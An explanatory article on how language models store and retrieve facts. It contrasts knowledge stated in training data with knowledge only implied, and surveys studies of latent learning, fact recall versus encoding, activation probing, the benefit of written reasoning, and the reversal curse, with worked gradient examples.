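# Explicit and latent knowledge in language models, and when weights support flexible use

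## What is the difference between explicit and latent knowledge?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of documents to predict text. People use it to answer questions, write software or hold conversations. The training documents imply far more than they state. For example, an encyclopedia might give a composer's year of birth in one article and the year their opera premiered in another. Together, these dates imply the composer's approximate age at the premiere, even if no sentence mentions it.

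Information is explicit when the training data states it in the form in which someone later asks for it, as with the two years in this example. It is latent when the data implies it but never states it in that form, as with the age. One sentence can carry both, depending on the question. "Plato taught Aristotle" is explicit information for someone who asks whom Plato taught, but latent for someone who asks who taught Aristotle, provided that no other document puts it the other way round. A model that has learned the sentence may answer the first question and fail at the second.

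### Information in the weights and in the prompt

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside its network. A large model has billions of weights, which are set during pretraining, the first long stage of training. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which a model acquires knowledge of language and the world by repeatedly predicting the next word.

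Take the words "The quick brown fox", the example in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), which treats whole words as tokens for simplicity. The next word in the training text is "jumps", so training should raise the probability of "jumps" above that of every other token in the vocabulary. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is about 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Over the whole corpus, as *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) sets out, pretraining approximately minimises the average of

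−log p(next token | all the tokens before it).

Nobody has to label the data, because the order of the tokens already supplies the right answers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes this as self-supervised learning, and notes that the context for each prediction grows as the text goes on. For a document that consists only of the words "Plato taught Aristotle", the loss is therefore a sum of three terms:

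−log p(Plato) − log p(taught | Plato) − log p(Aristotle | Plato taught).

Each term in the training objective concerns the probability of a word given the words to its left, and none concerns the probability of "Plato" after "Aristotle's teacher was". All predictions share the same weights, so an adjustment that improves a prediction in the objective may also improve this one, but the objective does not require it.

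Parametric learning is learning through changes to a model's weights, which are also called parameters. Fine-tuning is a form of parametric learning in which developers train an already trained model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. Supervised fine-tuning, a common type, keeps the next-token objective of pretraining. Fine-tuning is useful for studying latent information because experimenters can train a model on invented facts and know exactly what form those facts took in the training data.

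A model can also use information without any change to its weights by reading it in the prompt, the text that a user or program supplies when asking for an answer. This is called in-context learning. If the prompt contains "Plato taught Aristotle" followed by a question, the network can draw directly on all the words of that sentence when it processes the question, whatever the question is. The model doesn't retain the sentence after it is removed from the prompt.

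Information in a language model's weights lasts from one conversation to the next, but the model keeps no separate record of a training sentence that it could look up and reread. Instead, training on the sentence slightly changes a great many weights to improve particular predictions. Experiments are needed to determine whether those changes also serve other purposes. Psychologists studied a similar question in rats long before anyone studied it in language models.

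### From rats in mazes to language models

Hugh Blodgett reported in 1929 that rats could learn the layout of a maze while exploring it with no food at the end. Edward Tolman later built on the finding, most famously in a 1948 paper on "cognitive maps". In one of the best-known experiments, by Tolman and Charles Honzik in 1930, each rat ran the maze once a day. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data, rats that first found food on day 11 did as well from day 12 onward as rats that had found food every day. They had evidently learned the maze during the ten unrewarded days but had no reason to show it. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* that this contradicted theories in which learning happens because reward strengthens associations.

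Another version of the experiment comes closer to the problem in AI because the goal changed between learning and test. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty wandered through a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When experimenters put them back hungry or thirsty, they used what they had picked up in passing to hurry to the food or water they needed.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI in *Latent learning*. The paper defines latent learning as learning information that is irrelevant to the current task but might be useful in a future one. It argues that present AI systems mostly lack this ability, learning information only to the extent that it bears on the current task and later applying it only where a new task cues it directly or by association. The abstract of the revised version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June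 2026, describes the supporting tests as controlled and synthetic, so the evidence comes from small artificial worlds, not commercial chatbots.

The comparison with rats is imperfect because the rats went without a reward, whereas a language model receives a training signal on every token, including tokens that are irrelevant to any later question. Lampinen and colleagues trained maze-navigating agents with rewards, but they also added a training term that forced the network to reconstruct what it saw. The models therefore could not lower their loss by ignoring the irrelevant parts of their experience. If they later fail to use that information, it is more likely that they stored it in a form suited to the wrong task than that they didn't learn it.

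### A formal sketch

In Lampinen and colleagues' notation, x is a sequence of inputs, such as the sentences of a document, and t is a task cue, such as a question about the document. The function f gives the correct output for each pair, so in this example f(x, t) is the answer to the question. The model trains on sequences of the form [x, t, f(x, t)].

Some questions have the same answer whatever precedes them. The answer to "Who taught Aristotle?" is Plato, whether or not a document about the two comes before the question. In symbols, f(x′, t) = f(x, t) for some other input x′, which may be empty. Because the answer stays the same, a model that has practised answering the question with the document in view could learn to answer it without the document.

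Now suppose that a different task, t′, would also suit the same document and have the answer f(x, t′), and that the model has learned to do tasks like t′ from other documents. Lampinen and colleagues claim that training on [x, t, f(x, t)] will not in general store f(x, t′) in a way that the model can use when x is absent. They expect this even if the model would rate t′ a likely question to follow x, and even if it would answer t′ correctly with x in the prompt. Their reason is that nothing cued t′ or scored an answer to it during training on this document, so no adjustment pushed the weights directly towards a form that would help with t′ later.

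The notation also fits an agent in a maze, where x is the maze's name plus everything the agent has seen and done so far, t is an instruction such as "Go to the blue pyramid", and f(x, t) is the best next move. On its way, the agent passes a red sphere. Its observations contain what it would need to find the sphere again, but it never trained on the instruction t′, "Go to the red sphere", in that maze.

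For the Plato example, let x be the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", x′ an empty prompt, t the question "Who did Plato teach?" and t′ the question "Who taught Aristotle?". Combining the two questions with the two prompts gives four conditions:

| Question | Is the sentence in the prompt? | In symbols | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Yes | [x, t, f(x, t)] | Correct |
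| Who did Plato teach? | No | [x′, t, f(x, t)] | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Yes | [x, t′, f(x, t′)] | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | No | [x′, t′, f(x, t′)] | Usually wrong |

The question "Who did Plato teach?" runs in the trained direction. If the sentence about Plato teaching Aristotle is in the prompt, the model can either read the answer or recall it, so a correct answer shows little. Without the sentence, a correct answer has to come from the weights, which shows that training stored the fact. With the sentence back in the prompt, a correct answer to "Who taught Aristotle?" shows that the model can reverse the relation. Asking "Who taught Aristotle?" with an empty prompt requires both the stored fact and the reversal. Only this condition tests latent learning, because in the others the model either has the sentence in the prompt or gets a question in the trained direction.

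The example is only an illustration. Any large model will name Aristotle's teacher, because the relation appears many times in both directions in ordinary text. Experimenters use invented people, codes and mazes so they know that the reversed statement appears nowhere in the training data.

### Telling a latent failure from plain ignorance

A wrong answer alone does not reveal its cause. The model may never have stored the fact, or it may lack the skill that the question calls for. The four conditions yield three checks, and all of them have to hold before a failure counts as a failure to use latent information:

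1. The model can recall the information when the question matches the form of its training.
2. The model can do the task when the information is in the prompt.
3. The model still fails at the task when the information is not in the prompt.

A model that fails the recall check may simply not know the information. If it fails the task even with the information in the prompt, it has a problem with the task, and its memory may be fine. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers (the standard network design for language models) from scratch that answered without writing out any reasoning. These models passed both checks but scored near zero on held-out entries of invented codebooks and on reversed facts when the information was not in the prompt.

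Both passes and failures can be misleading. Recall can depend on how a question is worded, so a model that fails the recall check under one wording may still have stored the fact. A model can also pass the final test without making the intended inference. Suppose an experimenter removes the statement "eagles have wings" from the training data but leaves in many statements about other winged birds. The model may then answer correctly because eagles resemble those birds in the data. This resemblance is an associative cue, a regularity that lets the model answer correctly without the inference the test was meant to measure. Good tests remove these cues, for instance by making the wrong options resemble the right one.

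### What the claim leaves standing

Lampinen and colleagues accept that neural networks generalise, and write that they are "absolutely *not* arguing" the stronger claim that networks only memorise. They expect a network with enough training data to learn a task such as reversing a relation and to apply it to new documents in the prompt. They also expect it to learn associations among inputs, questions and answers, which are sometimes enough for it to answer pairings of input and question it never saw. For example, if every question about a certain document had the same answer, the network would not need to train on all of them. They cite further evidence that networks generalise to new combinations of familiar parts, to rare grammatical constructions and to new causal structures.

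Lampinen and colleagues describe one kind of generalisation that gradient descent seems to achieve poorly in present architectures: using a specific past experience for a sufficiently different task when nothing in the prompt restates it. Success on some other kind of generalisation test therefore does not refute their claim. A counterexample would be a model that reliably passes the fourth condition once the associative cues are gone. Some published experiments seem to provide one, because their models appear to combine facts stated in separate training documents. Lampinen and colleagues reply that associative cues may be enough to explain these results, and that the success rates are usually low in absolute terms. This reply is plausible, but it is a conjecture about other people's experiments, and they leave the exact boundary to future work.

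The word "sufficiently" also shows how informal the definition is. The definition assumes that a training sequence can be separated into an input, a task and an answer, but ordinary text seldom divides so neatly. In "Aristotle, whom Plato had taught, left Athens", the model predicts each word and then uses it as context for later words, and the sentence contains no question. Lampinen and colleagues concede that inputs, tasks and outputs are usually entangled in language modelling, and to some extent in their own maze experiments. They offer the symbols as an aid to intuition. To determine whether a question asks for latent information from a model trained on a large part of the web, we therefore have to check what the training data contained as well as apply the definition.

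### Other uses of "latent"

Much of the literature on language models uses "latent" in another sense, to describe what happens in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) defines latent reasoning as inference in several steps that takes place entirely in these states, with none of the steps written out. In written reasoning, often called chain of thought, the model produces intermediate steps as text before its answer. Latent reasoning appeals partly because a hidden state of 2,560 numbers carries about 40,960 bits by the survey's estimate, some 2,700 times the 15 or so that a token carries. *The Latent Space* (2026) draws the same contrast between "explicit space", where every state is a string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and the continuous states inside the network. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain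 of Thought* (2026) argues that hidden states often carry a decisive part of the computation before the written steps reveal it.

In that usage "latent" describes where the reasoning happens, whereas in "latent information" it describes how a fact relates to the training data. "Unwritten reasoning" is therefore a better name for inference inside the network. The two vary independently, since a model can reason about a sentence in its prompt without writing anything down, and it can write at length while trying to get at something its training data only implied. But writing can also make latent information easier to use. If a model writes "Plato taught Aristotle" before it answers, the sentence is then in its context, which turns the hardest of the four conditions into an easier one. Tests that allow written reasoning therefore measure a different ability from tests that forbid it.

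The term "latent learning" also has a second meaning. Xiong and colleagues use it for models that, like Tolman's rats, learn first without rewards and then with them. In the first phase, the models train on their own responses, with no reward for correct ones. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote its responses as free text, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 9.4 to 22.3 per cent in this phase. It reached 41.3 per cent after training with rewards, compared with 40.6 for the same model trained with rewards throughout. Across the six models in that comparison, the final advantage was modest, ranging from 0.4 to 3.1 points. The task stays the same throughout and only the reward changes, so the result has little bearing on whether a model can put old information to a new use.

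*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) draws the distinction another way. It defines explicit knowledge as whatever well-chosen prompts can draw out of a model quickly and reliably, and implicit knowledge as whatever some algorithm could extract given access to the model's probabilities. This distinction is based on how hard it is to get information out of a finished model, regardless of the information's form in the training data. The two classifications can disagree, since a fact can be explicit in the training data even though no ordinary question draws it out of the model.

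## Is a fact that a model gets wrong missing or only out of reach?

When a model answers a factual question wrongly, it may never have stored the fact during training, or its weights may hold the fact in a form that the question doesn't retrieve. A model that lacks the fact needs more training data or more weights, while one that has it needs a better way to retrieve it.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell missing facts from those only out of reach in 13 models that Google and OpenAI released in 2025. They say a model encodes a fact if the fact is stored in its weights, and recalls it if the model can produce it in answer to varied questions. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Two test encoding, four test recall, and four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

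### One fact, worked through

Suppose Wikipedia had an article that began: "The Skarrow Point lighthouse stands at the northern end of the island of Strell. It first shone in 1871 and had a resident keeper until 1984. Its designer was the engineer Edith Vance." The lighthouse and its designer are invented.

The first encoding task gives the model this text up to the words "the engineer" and asks for the rest of the sentence. The second keeps the earlier sentences but replaces the last one with a question, "Who designed the Skarrow Point lighthouse?" The recall questions come without the article. Two are direct questions, which follow the article's order and have Edith Vance as their answer. Two are reverse questions, such as "Which lighthouse did Edith Vance design?" In each pair, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other is more conversational.

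The model answers every question eight times, and another model marks the answers. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Answers that are too vague or evasive to mark count towards neither. A model encodes the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks. It knows the fact, in the paper's sense, only if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. One success in a favourable context is enough to suggest storage, but knowledge ought to survive a change of wording or direction.

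Here is how an imaginary model might do, assuming that every answer is either right or wrong:

| Question | Correct out of 8, no written reasoning | Correct out of 8, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the article's sentence | 3 | Not used |
| Answer a question after the article's opening | 6 | Not used |
| Who designed the lighthouse? (article's wording) | 7 | 8 |
| Who designed the lighthouse? (conversational) | 6 | 8 |
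| Which lighthouse did Vance design? (article's wording) | 2 | 6 |
| Which lighthouse did Vance design? (conversational) | 1 | 5 |

The model scores 0.75 on the second encoding task, so it encodes the fact. Without written reasoning, it scores only 0.25 and 0.125 on the reverse questions, so it does not know the fact. With written reasoning, its lowest score is 0.625, which is enough to pass. The paper calls written reasoning "thinking", so it classifies the fact as "recall with thinking".

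Small changes to the table would produce the other four profiles. If the model had passed all four recall questions without reasoning, the profile would be direct recall. If it had answered the last question correctly only four times with reasoning, its grade on that question would be exactly 0.5, which is not a pass, and the profile would be recall failure. If it had failed both encoding tasks and the recall questions, the profile would be encoding failure. If it had failed both encoding tasks but passed all four recall questions with reasoning, the profile would be inference without encoding, because the model might have worked out the answers from other facts. Calderon and colleagues always test encoding without written reasoning to keep such inference out of the encoding measure.

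### What the 13 models stored and recalled

Gemini 3 and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. But they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without written reasoning, and still missed 11 to 12 per cent with it. The table gives the profiles of five of the models as percentages of the facts.

| Model (all 2025) | Direct recall | Recall only with reasoning | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
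|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Most of the facts are missing from the smallest model. Within the Gemma 3 family, moving from 1 billion to 27 billion weights cut encoding failures from 85 to 23 per cent but raised recall failures from 13 to 32 per cent. The larger model encoded many facts that the smaller one had not, but still failed to recall them.

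The size of the recall problem depends partly on the strict definition of knowing, which requires a model to pass two direct and two reverse questions about a fact. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, both reverse questions for 74 per cent, and all four for only about 65 per cent. Someone who asked only direct questions, which follow the article's order, would see about half as many failures as the roughly 35 per cent found under the strict definition. The facts come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour as training data, so encoding rates may be lower for facts from elsewhere.

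The gap between popular and rare facts was wider in recall than in storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the rare ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. Earlier work had usually attributed errors on rare facts to limited storage capacity. Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, so awkward phrasing is unlikely to explain the trouble with reverse questions.

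### Recognising an answer without being able to produce it

Reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones when asked as multiple choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions. They interpret the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails on questions that need "B is A", as a problem of recall. Earlier fine-tuning experiments on invented facts had suggested that models do not learn the reverse at all.

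However, the result does not require a two-way association, because multiple choice puts the right answer in the prompt. Given the names of four lighthouses, a model can recall the designer of each, which is the direction the article states, and pick the lighthouse designed by Edith Vance. The wrong options can help too. In a sample item about a band formed by former members of Friends Again, one of the wrong options is Friends Again itself.

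Guessing is unlikely to explain this result, because a model that chose at random among four options would get five or more of eight questions right less than 3 per cent of the time. Recognition is therefore good evidence that the weights link the two names in some way and that the fact is not simply missing. It is weaker evidence about the direction of the link.

### Could the context give the answer away?

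The figure of 95 to 98 per cent depends on the assumption that a model stores a fact if it can complete the sentence in its original context. A model that doesn't store the fact could still complete the sentence, because the context, which is at least 30 words long, could make the answer easy to guess or lead the model to it through some other fact.

Calderon and colleagues kept the answer out of the context and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter out items that it judged easy to guess, which left 12,031 of 33,709 candidates. The instructions for choosing items warn, for example, against asking for the country after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg", since anyone can answer that without knowing the airline.

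But the context also has to point to a single answer, since otherwise a different completion would not be wrong. That requirement makes it harder to ensure that nobody can guess the answer. In one item that the filter's instructions give as a good example, the context states that the Panathenaic Stadium is in Athens, and the model has to name the event whose opening and closing ceremonies the stadium hosted after refurbishment. The answer is the first modern Olympics. A model could answer correctly from the fact that the modern Games began in Athens, without having stored anything about the stadium.

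Calderon and colleagues checked by hand 237 facts for which four strong models all failed at least one question, and removed 43. This is a sensible way to find broken questions, but it would not have caught many questions that were too easy for every model.

Gemma 3 1B saw the same contexts and encoded only 14 per cent of the facts, so fluency alone is not enough to guess the answer from most contexts, although a larger model can make better guesses. The frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts when Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, which rules out luck but not confident guessing. Running the encoding tasks on facts that first appeared after a model's training ended would be a more direct check, because any success would have to come from the context or from other knowledge. Calderon and colleagues relied on filtering instead, so an unknown share of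 the encoded facts may be good guesses.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, faced the same problem with a much smaller hint. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue without written reasoning. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families of 2024 and 2025. On English questions with answers of two or more tokens, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy.

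A first token such as "Edith" still narrows the possible answers, so Sok and colleagues call these errors "cue-recoverable" and do not assume that the models had stored the facts. To test for storage separately, they compared the correct start with a wrong start of the same type that the model had rated about equally likely. The models continued the correct start more confidently. Neither the type of answer nor its initial plausibility can explain this difference, so it is better evidence of storage than the corrected answers alone. The models could also correct most of the errors that the cue fixed by reasoning in writing, but they rarely found the right start when they had to search for it without help.

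### Evidence from internal activations

Researchers can also look for stored facts in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this with three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. To measure a model's knowledge of a fact, they paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

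Gemma 2's candidate answers to the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, among them "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. Gemma was more likely to generate the right answer than the wrong one in three of the pairs. When the researchers asked Gemma whether each answer was true, it gave "True" a higher probability for the right answer in five pairs. A simple linear classifier that they had trained on Gemma's activations ranked the right answer higher in all eight.

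Across the three models, the classifier's knowledge score was on average 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the best score from output probabilities. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma 2 and 14 per cent for Llama 3. The models wrote no reasoning in these tests. On 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

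Gekhman and colleagues (2025) reduced the risk that the classifier had learned a shortcut by keeping the facts in its training questions separate from those in the test. Its correct training examples were also the models' most likely answers, so a classifier that had only learned to favour likely answers would have given low ranks to answers the models never produced. The test still measures recognition, because the classifier receives the candidate answer along with the question. Even if a classifier can read something from the activations, the model may not be able to use it when answering.

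Many of these small models' errors may reflect missing knowledge. On average, their single most likely answer was right 21 per cent of the time. Even when the researchers added the true answer to the candidates wherever sampling had missed it, the classifier chose correctly for only 32 per cent of the questions. A better classifier might identify more of the right answers.

### Why writing helps a model remember

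Written reasoning can help a model answer even a one-step question like "Who designed the lighthouse?", though it is less obvious why it should help there than in problems with several steps. Calderon and colleagues found that, in the models that Google and OpenAI had trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model encoded but did not know directly, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of the facts that the model did not encode. Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. GPT-5, for example, gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

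Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism by switching written reasoning on and off in three 2025 models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models found more right answers with reasoning on, even when they had 100 attempts per question in both settings. Reasoning did not help more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, so breaking a question into parts was probably not the main reason for the improvement.

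Part of the benefit of reasoning came from computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates. Each extra token gives the network another round of processing before it answers. Writing the sentence only once helped less, and on SimpleQA-Verified the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens. At every length, filler helped less than real reasoning.

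The content of the reasoning mattered too. Gekhman and colleagues (2026) extracted the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mentioned while reasoning and removed any that gave the answer. They then supplied the rest as context with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of the same length, an effect they call factual priming.

For instance, when Gemini was asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, it named Jitari Malla. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly when it was given the extracted facts without the statement that Birendra was the tenth. The list may do more than prime the memory, since it turns "Who was tenth?" into "Who came after the ninth?", which is closer to how ordinary text presents the information.

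False hints that a model generates for itself can also lead it to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning texts led to a right answer 41.4 per cent of the time when all their stated facts were correct, and 26.4 per cent of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Some of the difference arises because hard questions produce both more false statements and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

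How much written reasoning helps may depend on how the model was trained. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 and the Gemini models became more consistent when they reasoned. Most of the Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, were more likely to get at least one of eight answers right but became less consistent. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that four models trained to reason do not produce their best reasoning for recall by default, and that rewarding correct answers during training can improve it.

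Training with rewards can improve recall even when a model doesn't write out its reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, to answer directly, and rewarded only correct answers. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions, so the models could not learn the test answers during training. On average, accuracy rose by about 27 per cent in relative terms. Llama 3.1 8B went from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

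Before this training, the models could usually produce the same right answers if they had 256 attempts, so the training mostly made them more likely to give answers they could already produce. It helped much less where right answers hardly ever appeared. After training, a model correctly answered only 6 to 13 per cent of the questions it had failed in all of 128 earlier attempts. On SimpleQA, where Llama began at 5.4 per cent, there was no improvement. The method needs an occasional right answer to reward, so its failure on such questions does not show whether the facts are missing or only very hard to reach.

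## Does learning a fact in one direction teach the reverse?

Calderon and colleagues found that models from 2025 had more trouble with reverse questions than with direct ones. But people outside the companies that built them can't check in which direction the training text stated each fact, so more direct tests of the reversal curse use invented facts.

### The original experiments

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on sentences about fictional celebrities invented by GPT-4. For 30 celebrities, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.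 Every fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order.

The test questions used new wordings, and the model answered without written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of questions that the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, answered exactly.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

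The figure of 50 per cent is low partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

Berglund and colleagues tested whether models had learned a link from description to name that was too weak to appear in their answers. They compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set, using four sizes of GPT-3 with three fine-tuning runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the 12 models. In 11 of them the right name was on average slightly less likely than the random one, so there is no sign that the small sample hid a weak link.

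Other training settings, more facts and a question-and-answer format did not help. Llama 1, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, failed in the same way. In a variant with instructions, Llama 1 models learned either with the question first ("Answer this question with this answer") or with the answer first ("Answer with this answer when you see this question"). They answered correctly over 80 per cent of the time after learning with the question first, but under 7 per cent of the time after learning with the answer first.

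The models could reverse statements. With the statement and three worked examples in the prompt, every size of GPT-3 reversed it correctly 97 to 100 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore meets all three conditions for a failure to use latent information.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name, it produced the child's for only 33 per cent of these pairs, even with ten attempts at each. Because GPT-4 had already got all of these pairs right in the other direction, the gap is larger than the difference between 79 and 33 per cent. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

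This result is less conclusive than the one with invented celebrities, because nobody knows how often GPT-4's training data put the parent first. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing personal information. The Llama 1 models had no such training, but they were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

The same asymmetry appears in memorised text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4 could supply the line after a given line of the American national anthem, but gave the wrong line when asked for the one before.

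### When answer options help, and when they do not

Later work showed that the outcome also depends on how the training sentence is built. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) taught the same invented celebrities to six open chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights and added four-option multiple-choice questions to the test. The table shows how Llama 3 8B, a Meta model from 2024, did when it was given a description and asked for the name, without writing out any reasoning. Scores without options measure how many words of the right answer appeared in the response. Scores with options are the percentage of questions answered correctly, and guessing would give 25.

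| Order in training | Score without options | Correct with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | 86.1 | 31.4 |

When the name came before the description in training, the model fails the reverse question if asked directly but can answer it when given options to choose from. When the description came first, the model can answer the question directly but does little better than chance when given options. All six models followed this pattern.

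Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start from names. When they asked the fine-tuned Llama 2 and Vicuna models to write a relevant fact before choosing an answer, the fact had a name as its subject in 70 to 100 per cent of cases. Asked to choose the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", one model first wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it, though he was one of the wrong options. Measurements of information flow in Llama 2 also indicated that names influenced the final choice more than descriptions did.

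A model can answer a multiple-choice question by recalling the description that goes with each name, but only if the name came first in training. Lin and colleagues conclude that models can generalise to the reverse when the name and description both appear in the question, and that their difficulty is with recalling backwards. But if the weights held a link that worked in both directions, models should also have been able to recall descriptions from names when the description came first in training. Their failure to do so weakens the argument, made for 2025 models from multiple-choice tests, that the association exists in both directions and only recall fails.

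The habit was hard to remove through training. Lin and colleagues extended training from 3 to 20 passes over the data, then added practice questions about other celebrities. Answers improved for the celebrities covered in the practice questions but stayed near chance for the rest.

### Which prediction receives the training signal

As with "Plato taught Aristotle", a model trained to predict the next token in "A is B" never has to predict A from B. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences in a model simple enough to calculate by hand. Its weights amount to a table of scores, where Y(t, s) is how strongly a token s in the context supports predicting t. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their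 sum.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the single training text is "A B". At the start all scores are zero, so each token has a probability of 0.25 after A. For the loss −log p(B | A), the gradient with respect to each score is

- p(B) − 1 for Y(B, A), which is −0.75;
- p(t) for every other Y(t, A), which is 0.25.

With a step size of 1, one step of gradient descent raises Y(B, A) to 0.75 and lowers the other three scores for predictions after A to −0.25. The probability of B after A rises from 0.25 to about 0.48, and with further steps it approaches 1.

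The reverse question depends on different entries, the scores Y(t, B) for predictions after B. B appeared in this training text only as a target, never as context, so the loss does not depend on these scores and their gradient is zero. Training therefore leaves them unchanged, and the probability of A after B remains 0.25 however long training lasts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would remain one in 50,000.

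Berglund and colleagues had informally suggested much the same. When a model is trained on "A is B", it would make sense for the update to add information about A to the model's representation of B. But gradient descent is "myopic", meaning that it improves the current prediction without regard to later questions.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures (2026)* also attributes the failure to word order. In its controlled experiments with networks of facts, models were almost equally accurate in each direction when the training data included both orders. The experiments found that the failure was not caused by misunderstanding inverse relations, such as "parent of" and "child of".

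### A worked example with shared weights

The calculation above treats every entry in the table as independent, but predictions in a real network share weights, so training on one direction could in principle affect the other. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer whose table of scores is the product of two matrices, so changing either matrix generally alters many scores at once.

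Many such tables fit the same training facts. For this model, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values. The norm is low when a few patterns account for all the rows, so training tends to produce simple tables. But Ma and colleagues prove that training on forward facts alone still leaves the entries that distinguish one reverse answer from another at zero.

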